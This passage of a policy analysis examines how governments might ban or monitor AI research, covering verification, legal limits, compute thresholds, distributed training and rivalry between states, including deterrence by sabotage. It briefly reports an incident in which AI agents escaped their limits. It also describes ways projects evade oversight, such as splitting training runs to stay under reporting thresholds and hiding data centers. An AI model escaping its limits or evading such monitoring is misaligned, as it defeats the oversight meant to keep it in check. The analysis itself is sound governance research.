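If the guess is right, even a partly effective ban would keep chip limits effective for much longer. If research effort and the rate of progress both fell to 10%, then after five years 16 unmonitored chips could do work that takes about 28 chips today, compared with almost 3,900 without a ban. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because a smaller workforce duplicates less work. If a tenth of the effort produced a third of the progress, the 16 chips could do the work of about 100.

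Criminal penalties deter companies and academics much more than they deter a state that secretly directs the research. A ban might therefore stop 95% of all research effort but leave the most dangerous project, the one other states most wanted to prevent.

### What automation would change

Those estimates count people, but Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched human experts, a thousandth of OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of 20,000 researchers. That is roughly as many people as Scher estimates work in the whole field. Tracking experts would reveal little about such a project, so inspectors would have to find the chips.

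Scher considers secret data centers the most difficult problem because a covert project, which now needs both experts and compute, may need only compute once AI research is automated.

The 1–10% guess would not carry over either, since it depends on people fearing punishment and loss of income. Somebody would still have to own the chips and start the work, and that person could be punished. But a project with five employees has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one with 500.

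Automating the research would make some checks easier, because a company can record everything its AI agents write. Doing the same to its staff would be grossly intrusive. A ban might therefore become easier to check inside declared companies, though it might also become harder to check everywhere else.

Limits on human researchers would work best before AI can do the research without them. Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before that point, but a government that acted so early would have less evidence of danger to show legislators and courts.

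### Earlier attempts to stop research

Early in the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that one unpublished paper showed graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer. Because the paper was kept secret, their mistake went uncorrected, and they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard's group kept doing the research, so this is a precedent for withholding results from a rival rather than for a ban.

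Biologists paused some of their own work in 1974, when a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, the Asilomar conference in California replaced the pause with voluntary guidelines. Scher and colleagues point out that the guidelines still prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The case shows that scientists may accept limits on work they fear they can't contain. However, the pause was short and covered only a few kinds of experiment, and there was hardly any industry pressing biologists to continue.

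The ban on human cloning has lasted longer. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries outlawed attempts to produce a cloned baby. The United States has no federal ban, and a 2005 United Nations declaration is not binding, yet nobody has shown that a cloned human has been born. Laws and public disapproval may have been enough because cloning a person is risky and offers little profit or military advantage, whereas advanced AI offers a great deal of both.

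The Soviet biological weapons program is the strongest warning that a country can sign a ban and secretly break it. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing these weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the country was then beginning a massive expansion of its program. An organization called Biopreparat ran a hidden network of laboratories and factories, and the program turned smallpox and anthrax into weapons.

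The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the convention had no formal verification system. American intelligence on the Soviet program in the 1970s was meager and often of dubious value. Chas Bartolome (2022) writes in *Biopreparat* that the program's full extent became known only after two senior insiders, Vladimir Pasechnik and Kanatjan Alibekov, defected. This supports Scher's faith in whistleblowers, but Pasechnik did not defect until 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, and Soviet officials denied everything when the American and British governments confronted Moscow in 1990. A ban on AI research would be useless if violations took similarly long to discover.

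Suspicion may have contributed to the Soviet cheating. In the late 1960s the United States ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons program. The campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. A state that thinks its rival is cheating has a reason to cheat too, so inspections have to reassure honest states as well as catch dishonest ones.

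Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, who later complained that many Western delegations had taken the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model. Scher's list borrows from the same convention. AI research may fit that model even less well than biology does, since small teams can do some of it on ordinary-looking computers.

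The closest current case is the disputed request to pause AI research on cryptography. VandeHei says officials and companies had discussed the findings since the summer and kept them secret for months. A handful of companies can evidently keep findings secret, but outsiders have no way to check whether they also stopped the research.

### Free speech and the powers of Congress

The US Constitution would be a serious obstacle to a ban on publishing AI research. Mark and Scher call such a ban a "classic prior restraint", a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. American courts presume that these orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

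Computer code can count as speech. In the 1990s the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program, and federal courts sided with him. The appeals court distinguished between source code, which people use to share ideas, and object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect AI training algorithms, which researchers read and discuss, but not model weights. The Supreme Court never heard the Bernstein case, so the question is still open.

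The judge who blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979 reasoned that free speech means nothing to people who have died. People already knew what such a bomb could do. In 2025, Mark and Scher found no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can escape their limits, but it did not come close to causing irreparable damage to the country. Courts might therefore approve a ban only after the kind of disaster it was meant to prevent.

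A ban on running certain experiments would probably stand up better in court than a ban on writing about them. Courts have often upheld limits on what software does, including restrictions on code that helps people make untraceable guns.

A ban might also be easier to defend in court if the research is automated. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues that limits on AI may raise serious constitutional issues if they affect human speakers, writers, listeners or readers. A ban on publishing research would affect all of these people, but a ban on AI agents running experiments that nobody reads might not affect any of them. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, thinks most current proposals to regulate AI would fail in court. But his examples, such as bans on AI companions for minors, concern what AI says to the public, so they offer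 little guidance on rules about how companies develop it.

Even if Congress passed the new law needed for a ban, the agency in charge might act too slowly. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment and up to 90 more days in a final review. Together these steps can take about seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. Approval to collect information from companies can take up to 208 days. A definition of forbidden methods could be out of date before it took effect, although Congress could exempt the agency from many of these steps.

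These legal conclusions are tentative. In its summary of *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the paper a starting point because the subject is outside the supervising team's expertise.

### Surveillance, abuse and lost benefits

A research ban would put many people who had done nothing illegal under suspicion. Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detector tests and workplaces where staff can't have their phones. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's scientists and monitor the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics.

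Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He prefers less intrusive methods, such as whistleblower channels and automated reviews that alert a person only when something looks wrong. These methods would help, but officials would still decide whose work was close enough to the banned research to justify monitoring. Many critics already doubted the government's motives for the June export order, and a vague ban would give a future administration many more opportunities to punish a company it disliked.

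Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivaled power. This is a strong argument if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the surveillance would begin now, perhaps long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

A ban would also deprive the public of better general-purpose AI, though people could keep using existing models and developing specialized ones. Training would be more expensive and chips less efficient than they could have been, so data centers would use more electricity.

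Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable and think making superintelligence safe could take decades. One objection is that AI could do much of the safety research, so a short pause might be enough. They answer that early AI systems may not be good enough at research to solve the problem, and that more capable ones may not be trustworthy. Anyone more optimistic about automated safety research has less reason to accept a long ban.

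The treaty proposal suggests lifting the restrictions after safety researchers have spent several years building a record of solving such problems. It leaves the exact conditions to later negotiation, so a state that signed would not know how long the ban might last.

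## What changes when only large projects are watched?

A research ban would cover work of every size, including experiments on a handful of chips. Most governments would find it far easier to watch only projects that use a lot of hardware. How much they would miss depends on what researchers, human or automated, can achieve with little compute.

### Three regimes

A government that watches no AI projects spends almost nothing on monitoring and restricts nobody. It still learns what companies choose to publish, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its code AI writes. But if a company keeps its best model for internal research, officials may not learn that the research has sped up until they see the consequences.

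A government that watches large projects could count chips and measure training runs to learn who can build a frontier model. It could also use size to identify the leading companies and station inspectors inside them. The inspectors would see small experiments as well as large ones, so most of the unwatched research would be in universities, startups and people's homes, or in hidden projects.

Governments would have to watch researchers to cover small projects too, because small clusters of chips are too easy to miss. Scher describes a cluster of about eight H100s as "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters worldwide. Officials would have to interview perhaps tens of thousands of researchers, monitor their work devices and review their papers before publication.

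| | No watching | Large projects only | Research at every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can work unobserved | Everyone | Universities, startups, hobbyists and hidden projects | Hidden projects, especially those a state protects |
| What the state learns | What companies publish | Where most AI chips are and who runs large training jobs; with inspectors, how leading companies use AI in research | The same, plus who is working on new methods elsewhere |
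| Cost in money | Almost none | At least $84 million a year, the budget proposed for CAISI, plus the cost of tracking chips | Unknown, but probably much higher |
| Cost in liberty | None | Mostly limited to a few large companies | Surveillance of many people who have done nothing wrong |
| How it fails | Officials find out too late | Better methods bring dangerous abilities below the threshold | Small groups escape notice, and officials may abuse their powers |

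Governments can watch large projects with little effort relative to what they learn. Extending this to everyone else would take far more effort, so it makes sense only if small projects can contribute a lot to dangerous AI.

### What researchers have found with few chips

Small projects have contributed a good deal so far. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) traced 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models whose weights anyone can download. He used the original papers to estimate how much computation and hardware the experiments behind each innovation used. A limit of eight H100s, worth about $250,000 in 2025, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a limit on total operations set at the number used to train GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

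The transformer came from a single machine whose eight older chips together had less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed very little computation, mostly because they were faster ways to get the same mathematical result. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test. ZeRO, a method of spreading training across chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

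Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study counts only the experiments in the original papers. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do after the main training run. These gaps make small projects look more productive than they were. But the researchers in the study had little reason to save compute, and people working under a strict limit would probably manage with less.

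The hardware needed for a typical innovation has also been roughly doubling every year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. A cluster that size would be far above the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips, but too small for satellites to pick out.

### What appears only at scale

Other evidence suggests that small projects miss most of the benefit of new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without particular improvements, and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared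 with 21.7 if the separate gains were multiplied. Even including published estimates for improvements they did not test, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Much of the remaining gain seems to come from methods that become more valuable as developers use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, a factor of about 3,400, with shares measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

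If this is right, a limit on compute would slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. An idea that is valuable in a large model may look ordinary or even harmful in a small test, so researchers without much hardware might drop it.

However, the largest models in the experiments had only 29 million weights, whereas leading models have hundreds of billions or more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho objects that the results depend on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. The study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length.

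The two studies are compatible. Researchers invented the transformer on a very small machine, but it became far more valuable on large ones. A government that watched only large projects would probably miss the invention of the next such method, but could see a company start to use it at scale. Inspectors inside the company would recognize the new method in its code. Officials who only counted chips would see a training run of ordinary size and might not learn until later that it had produced a much better model.

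### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Small projects become more dangerous as methods improve. Suppose some ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, and the state watches only runs above 10^24. Once methods are 100 times as efficient, a developer can produce the ability without crossing the threshold. If the compute required falls by a factor of g every year, this takes log(100)/log(g) years, which is 4.2 years at a factor of 3, two years at 10 and 1.1 years at 60.

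Researchers disagree about the rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about 3 or 4 a year, one of them from Amodei. Ho reviews a wider set and settles on 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but he acknowledges that he might give a different answer on another day.

The factor of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025), which compares the training compute of models with similar test scores. This figure is a weighted average across score levels, including one where the compute required apparently fell 30,000-fold in a year. The median result is 16, and Scher's best guess for the following year is 20. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable but expected the compute needed for one fairly high score to fall about 13-fold in a year. A factor of 10 or 20 therefore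 seems a safer basis for planning than 3 or 60.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a much lower figure, based on small models trained with publicly known methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Efficiency improved by a factor of only 1.57 a year, which would keep the ability above the threshold for about ten years. But the largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in this example, and the experiment left out reinforcement learning and AI-generated data. Better data produced a 12-fold gain over the period, compared with 3.7-fold from better model designs and training methods. Gains from data make the threshold harder to protect, because people can select and clean data without many chips.

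These estimates also measure somewhat different things. Scher separates progress at the frontier from catch-up, in which others reproduce an existing ability with less compute. Catch-up matters more for a threshold, and it is probably faster because followers can learn from the leader's published methods or train on its model's answers. If a treaty stopped large training runs, followers would have no new frontier models to learn from, so the fast rates apply best to abilities that some model already has.

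The calculation also assumes that methods help a run of 10^24 FLOP as much as one of 10^26, which the results of Gundlach and colleagues make doubtful. It leaves out the possibility that a weaker model could reach the ability by running for longer, which would shorten the wait.

A government could keep lowering the threshold, but if better methods cut the compute required tenfold every year, it would have to cut the threshold tenfold every year to stay a factor of 100 below that requirement. After two years the threshold would be 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week.

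### How much time a research ban could add

Restrictions on research could keep a threshold useful for longer. Suppose a ban leaves 5% of the former research effort, which is near the middle of Scher's informal guess, and that before the ban, methods were improving tenfold each year. Suppose also that two tenfold gains would bring the ability below the threshold. If progress is proportional to effort, each gain takes 20 years instead of one, and the threshold lasts 40 years. If progress is proportional to the square root of effort, it continues at about 22% of its old rate, and the threshold lasts about nine years.

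| Yearly gain in efficiency before the ban | Years until the ability slips under, no ban | With a ban, if progress follows the square root of effort | With a ban, if progress is proportional to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 19 | 84 |
| 10 times | 2 | 9 | 40 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 5 | 22 |

The square root is a rough way to allow for duplicated work. Nobody has measured how progress would respond to such a large cut. The remaining researchers might also be unusually good, particularly if a government had recruited them for a secret project.

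A constant rate over several decades is implausible too. One breakthrough could eliminate years of the expected delay, or the easy discoveries could run out. And if much of the past gain came from larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, limiting those runs would produce some of the delay by itself. A ban could therefore plausibly extend the life of a threshold by several years, but relying on 40 years would be unwise.

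All these figures also assume that people do the research. If AI agents multiplied the remaining researchers' output by 20, total effort would return to its level before the ban, and the threshold would go out of date as quickly as it did then.

### Research by inference

A training threshold applies when someone creates an AI system. An automated researcher has already been trained when it starts work, so it needs chips only for inference and experiments. If its experiments are small, none of its work involves a large training run.

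*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes an early example. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, had an AI agent look for ways to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the software company Shopify, tried the same system on a model using company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments overnight.

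These are modest gains on simple systems. Karpathy's training code was only 630 lines long, and critics said that older software for tuning AI models already did much of this. He replied that one of the older methods was useless compared with an agent that can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and use the internet. He expects every leading laboratory to have groups of agents try ideas on small models and then test the best ones at increasing scales. Governments that monitored only large projects would detect only the last of those tests.

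A hidden project would also struggle to run those larger tests. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes an economic formula in which research labor and compute are only partly interchangeable. With one choice of numbers, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would raise the pace of software progress to at most about 30 times today's. In the standard version of the formula, this ceiling is proportional to the available compute, so a project with a hundredth of today's research compute could never exceed about a third of today's pace, however many agents it had.

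This is a good reason to think that limits on chips would still matter after automation. But the ceiling depends heavily on how easily labor can replace compute, and Whitfill and Wu's two models gave conflicting results on that. A hidden project could also take new methods from published research instead of discovering them all itself.

Under a regime that watches only large projects, inspectors can therefore concentrate on large training runs until someone builds the first model that can automate AI research. After that, they have to keep track of everyone who might have a copy. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training normally leaves copies on many chips, and a company that deleted a dangerous model would currently have no reliable way to prove to a rival government that every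 copy was gone.

### The danger of unused hardware

A limit on large training runs might also let computing power build up while researchers continue to improve their methods, which could make an eventual intelligence explosion more sudden. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) helps explain why. It starts from a forecast then common among people who expected a "singularity", a term they used for much the same thing as an intelligence explosion. They expected cheap hardware to exceed the processing power of the human brain within several decades and the right software to follow within another two decades, so that human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

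The weak step is the one from hardware to software. Sandberg's talk summary *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) observes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without a comparable leap in machine intelligence. Perhaps AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another. In that case 10,000 people working for one year would probably achieve less than 1,000 people working for ten.

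If hardware is the main limit, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They won't be able to run many copies, so an intelligence explosion can begin only as fast as they get more hardware. If software is the limit, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing insight. Whoever finds it can immediately run many copies of the AI, or run it much faster. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early singularity would probably be gradual and a late one sudden.

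A sudden advance in AI would be harder to prepare for, because it would follow years of disappointing results and few people would want to pay for precautions. Sandberg mentioned deliberately slowing the improvement of computer chips, but asked who would want to do that.

A rule that limits training runs but allows unlimited chip production and small-scale research could make the sudden case more likely. The longer the rule lasted, the more hardware someone could redirect to AI research after a breakthrough or the rule's collapse. To prevent this, the draft treaty would restrict research into better chips and keep all large clusters under inspection.

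So far, AI progress has looked more limited by hardware than by insight. Companies train leading models with about as much compute as they can get, and some methods appear to help mainly at scale, so it is hard to separate insight from hardware as neatly as the 2010 argument does. But a smaller version of the problem already exists, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. If Chan and colleagues are right, OpenAI could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on chips it already has, as soon as it had a good enough model.

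### Training in many places at once

Developers can also train one model on chips in several places, a method called distributed training. This weakens any rule that depends on finding large clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) uses the term "compute structuring" for dividing a run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to money launderers splitting up payments that a bank would otherwise have to report. The cloud companies might be able to detect compute structuring if they shared information with each other.

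Some small companies openly train models over the internet, on chips that belong to many different people. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest of these runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models. The compute used in these runs was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

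Epoch AI doubts that internet training networks will reach the frontier this decade, because the organizers would have to find enough chips. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, is the largest project of its kind so far. At its peak, it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin runs on about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI chips to train a frontier model. From such comparisons, Epoch AI estimates that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

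Internet training runs would cross a low threshold much sooner. The largest had already used more than half of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and at 20-fold annual growth, such runs would pass that limit in about two months. They would pass California's threshold of 10^26 in less than two years. However, a government can easily find a network that publicly recruits strangers. A secret run would need many hidden sites under one owner and would be less efficient than an ordinary run. Spreading a run from one site to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and the loss grows as more sites join.

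Large companies are improving distributed training for ordinary business reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for training one model across distant data centers, over slower connections and with more tolerance for hardware failures. The draft treaty would restrict such research, however useful it is.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites a skeptic named Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This objection is strong against a regime that has to catch every forbidden run, but much weaker if the aim is only to find the leading projects, because rich companies can afford large data centers and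 train more efficiently in them.

### How people respond to a threshold

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett expects that some governments might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or leave the chips in military data centers unregistered. Smugglers would have more customers, and researchers could move to countries that refused inspections. A few of these countries might yield to diplomatic or economic pressure, but one with enough unregistered chips could become a base where people from other countries do forbidden work.

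A limit on compute also encourages people to use less of it. Barnett thinks a strict cap could shift research toward methods that take few resources to develop and suit AI systems that need little training compute. Those methods make the cap obsolete. The effect would be strongest among clever people just below the threshold, who would gain the most from each improvement. A large company could also pay small outside laboratories to try ideas that its inspectors would question.

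Most projects below the threshold, such as a hospital training a model to read scans or a university group studying how language models work, would be small because they have no need to be large. But exempting them would also hide the few people who stay small to avoid attention, because their hardware would not distinguish them from the others.

A government that routinely watches only large projects could still find some of the small ones. It could reward whistleblowers, let investigators examine a small project when they have specific evidence against it, and look into any model that performs far better than its known compute would explain. These measures would miss some projects, but they would make it riskier to hide a serious effort involving more than a few people, and they would leave most researchers alone.

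### Which mistakes a government could undo

A government might decide to watch only large projects now and add wider controls later if it needs them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett examines whether it would still be able to, and lists 15 developments that could prevent governments from restraining AI. They fall into four groups: governments could lose track of the hardware, thresholds could stop working, someone could create a catastrophically dangerous model, and restraint could become politically impossible.

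Some of these developments would be easier to reverse than others. A state that refuses inspections can later allow them, and a government can reduce the political influence of AI companies. It would be difficult to collect chips once they had spread widely, or to wean a society off AI it depended on. Barnett considers five of the developments almost impossible to undo, including better algorithms, new approaches that need much less compute, and the creation or release of a dangerous model.

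Nobody knows where the points of no return are. For example, a government can't tell how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore recommends acting early, while the costs are still fairly low. States would register AI chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop better ways to monitor hardware, require companies to report on their models' abilities, and start talking to rival governments.

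This is a strong case for tracking chips soon, because tracking them gets harder every year and a register would be useful under almost any policy. It is a weaker case for monitoring small-scale research, because the possibility that a delay is irreversible could justify almost any restriction, however remote the danger. Governments can also find it hard to give up surveillance powers, so acting too early could be a lasting mistake too.

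## What can a state do about a rival's project?

A government learns little about research abroad by registering chips and inspecting companies at home. A state that fears a rival's project can try to outpace it, threaten to sabotage it, or agree on limits with the government behind it. In 2026 the United States mostly tried to outpace China, although the two governments also began to talk.

### Staying ahead

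A state can widen its lead by speeding up its own research or by slowing its rival's. Just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened chip restrictions meant to slow China's research. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He thought China's own chipmakers were probably many years behind.

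A lead might also make the leader more careful by giving it time to test its systems. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this with a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

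Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the second team can overtake a leader whose safety is s only by cutting its own safety to just below s minus the gap in capability. Winning is then worth about s − gap, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where s is the chance that the leader's AI works, e is enmity, and 1 − e is the value the second team places on that outcome. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s − gap is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > gap/e. The leader can therefore set its safety at gap/e, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

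With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4. A leader that then chose a safety of 0.6 would lose the race, because the second team would rather win with a safety of almost 0.4 than lose, which would be worth only 0.3 to it.

In this model, halving the enmity improves the leader's safety as much as doubling the lead. A policy that widens the lead can still reduce safety if it makes the rival more hostile. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody can measure these quantities for real countries, but the example shows why the size of a lead is a poor measure of safety.

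### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about the race can make it more dangerous. They compared races in which each team knows no team's capability, only its own, or every team's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams. A wider range of capabilities means skill matters more and cutting corners matters less.

| Enmity | Range of capabilities | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
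|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about the standings can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result, but it would bear the extra risk if it won. When the standings are public, teams that are close together know that cutting a few corners could decide the race. More competitors usually make this worse. In the second row of the table, having five teams instead of two would raise the figure for a public race from 42% to 67%.

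This seems to count against the monitoring that many proposals recommend, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the safest case, teams don't even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers had little idea how hard AI would be to build. It is much less true now that companies constantly test their models. The realistic choice is between private and public knowledge, and in the table either can be safer.

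The teams also choose their precautions only once, and only the winner's choice matters. Most importantly, they can't inspect one another, make a deal or sabotage the leader, so they can only use what they learn to race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that coordination could help teams escape the race, and that secrecy can make trust harder to build. The result is a good reason to worry about states that watch each other without any agreement, but it tells us much less about states that use the same information to check that both are keeping a promise.

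Self-improving research makes the model's winner-takes-all assumption more plausible, because a small lead could grow into a decisive one. It could also make leaders accept more risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic device would ignite the atmosphere.

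### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A team that falls behind in the model has to accept defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a real state would attack the leader's project before accepting defeat. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper.

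Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's bid for superintelligence threatens other states whether it fails or succeeds. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Other states would therefore rather disable the project than wait. The researchers believe the AI powers are already in this position, and that the threat of sabotage can restrain them without a treaty as long as each side recognizes it. As a precedent for preventive attack, they note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

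The main project that "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterring is an "intelligence recursion", its term for fully automated AI research. According to the paper, loss of control is highly likely if people start one at full speed with existing safeguards.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes escalating steps a state could take against a rival's project. The state would start by spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings. It might then move to covert sabotage, such as stealing model weights, making chips fail more often or spoiling a training run. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so the victim might mistake sabotage for a bug. The next step is open cyberattacks that delete code or disable data centers and power plants, followed by physical strikes on the same targets. The most severe steps are attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against things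 that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect a large project against all of this. Missiles can reach data centers above ground. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data center would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and enemies could sabotage it during the years of construction.

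Keeping the standoff stable would take work. Each side would have to know that the other was ready to attack and understand the steps of escalation, so that it didn't mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, and build data centers far from cities in case someone uses missiles anyway. They should also keep large numbers of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which the threat of attack might not deter. And they should agree not to fortify data centers, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.

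### Could a state see what it was supposed to attack?

The main difficulty is detection, because a state can't deter a project it doesn't know about. Preparations for a huge new data center are visible, but an intelligence explosion driven by software could begin on chips a company already has, with no visible change to its buildings. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of AI research could happen without outsiders noticing. METR reached only a rough estimate even with Anthropic's cooperation, and a foreign intelligence agency would have to do the same job without it.

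Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about spying. They write that an agency could spy on most AI companies through a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service. They also think the threat of sabotage would give a state leverage to demand inspections, which AI systems might one day carry out.

Spying could reveal a good deal while thousands of people still discuss the work. It may reveal less once AI agents do most of the research and only a few people know the plans, although a spy who reached the agents' logs would find a very complete record. What spies can learn also depends heavily on how well companies protect themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend security that could stop well-financed terrorists, but they don't call for protection from the most determined states. That suits deterrence, because states could still look inside each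 other's projects, but it conflicts with the advice of Harris and Harris, who want American laboratories to keep Chinese spies out.

Even a state with excellent spies would have to decide when to act, and automation increases gradually, without an unmistakable event like a missile launch. A rival could not tell from Anthropic's figures on its automated research, for example, when to attack. Full automation is a clearer threshold, but a state that waited for it might act too late. If it acted earlier, it might attack a company that was only using AI as an ordinary research tool.

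Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and list defining thresholds and signaling intentions among the "wicked" problems of deterrence, which are open-ended and have no final solution. In their account, any rival that considers a project an unacceptable risk may disable it, so a developer has to guess how others see its work. That uncertainty might make a cautious government slow down, but a government that expected an attack whatever it did might hide its research or hurry to finish.

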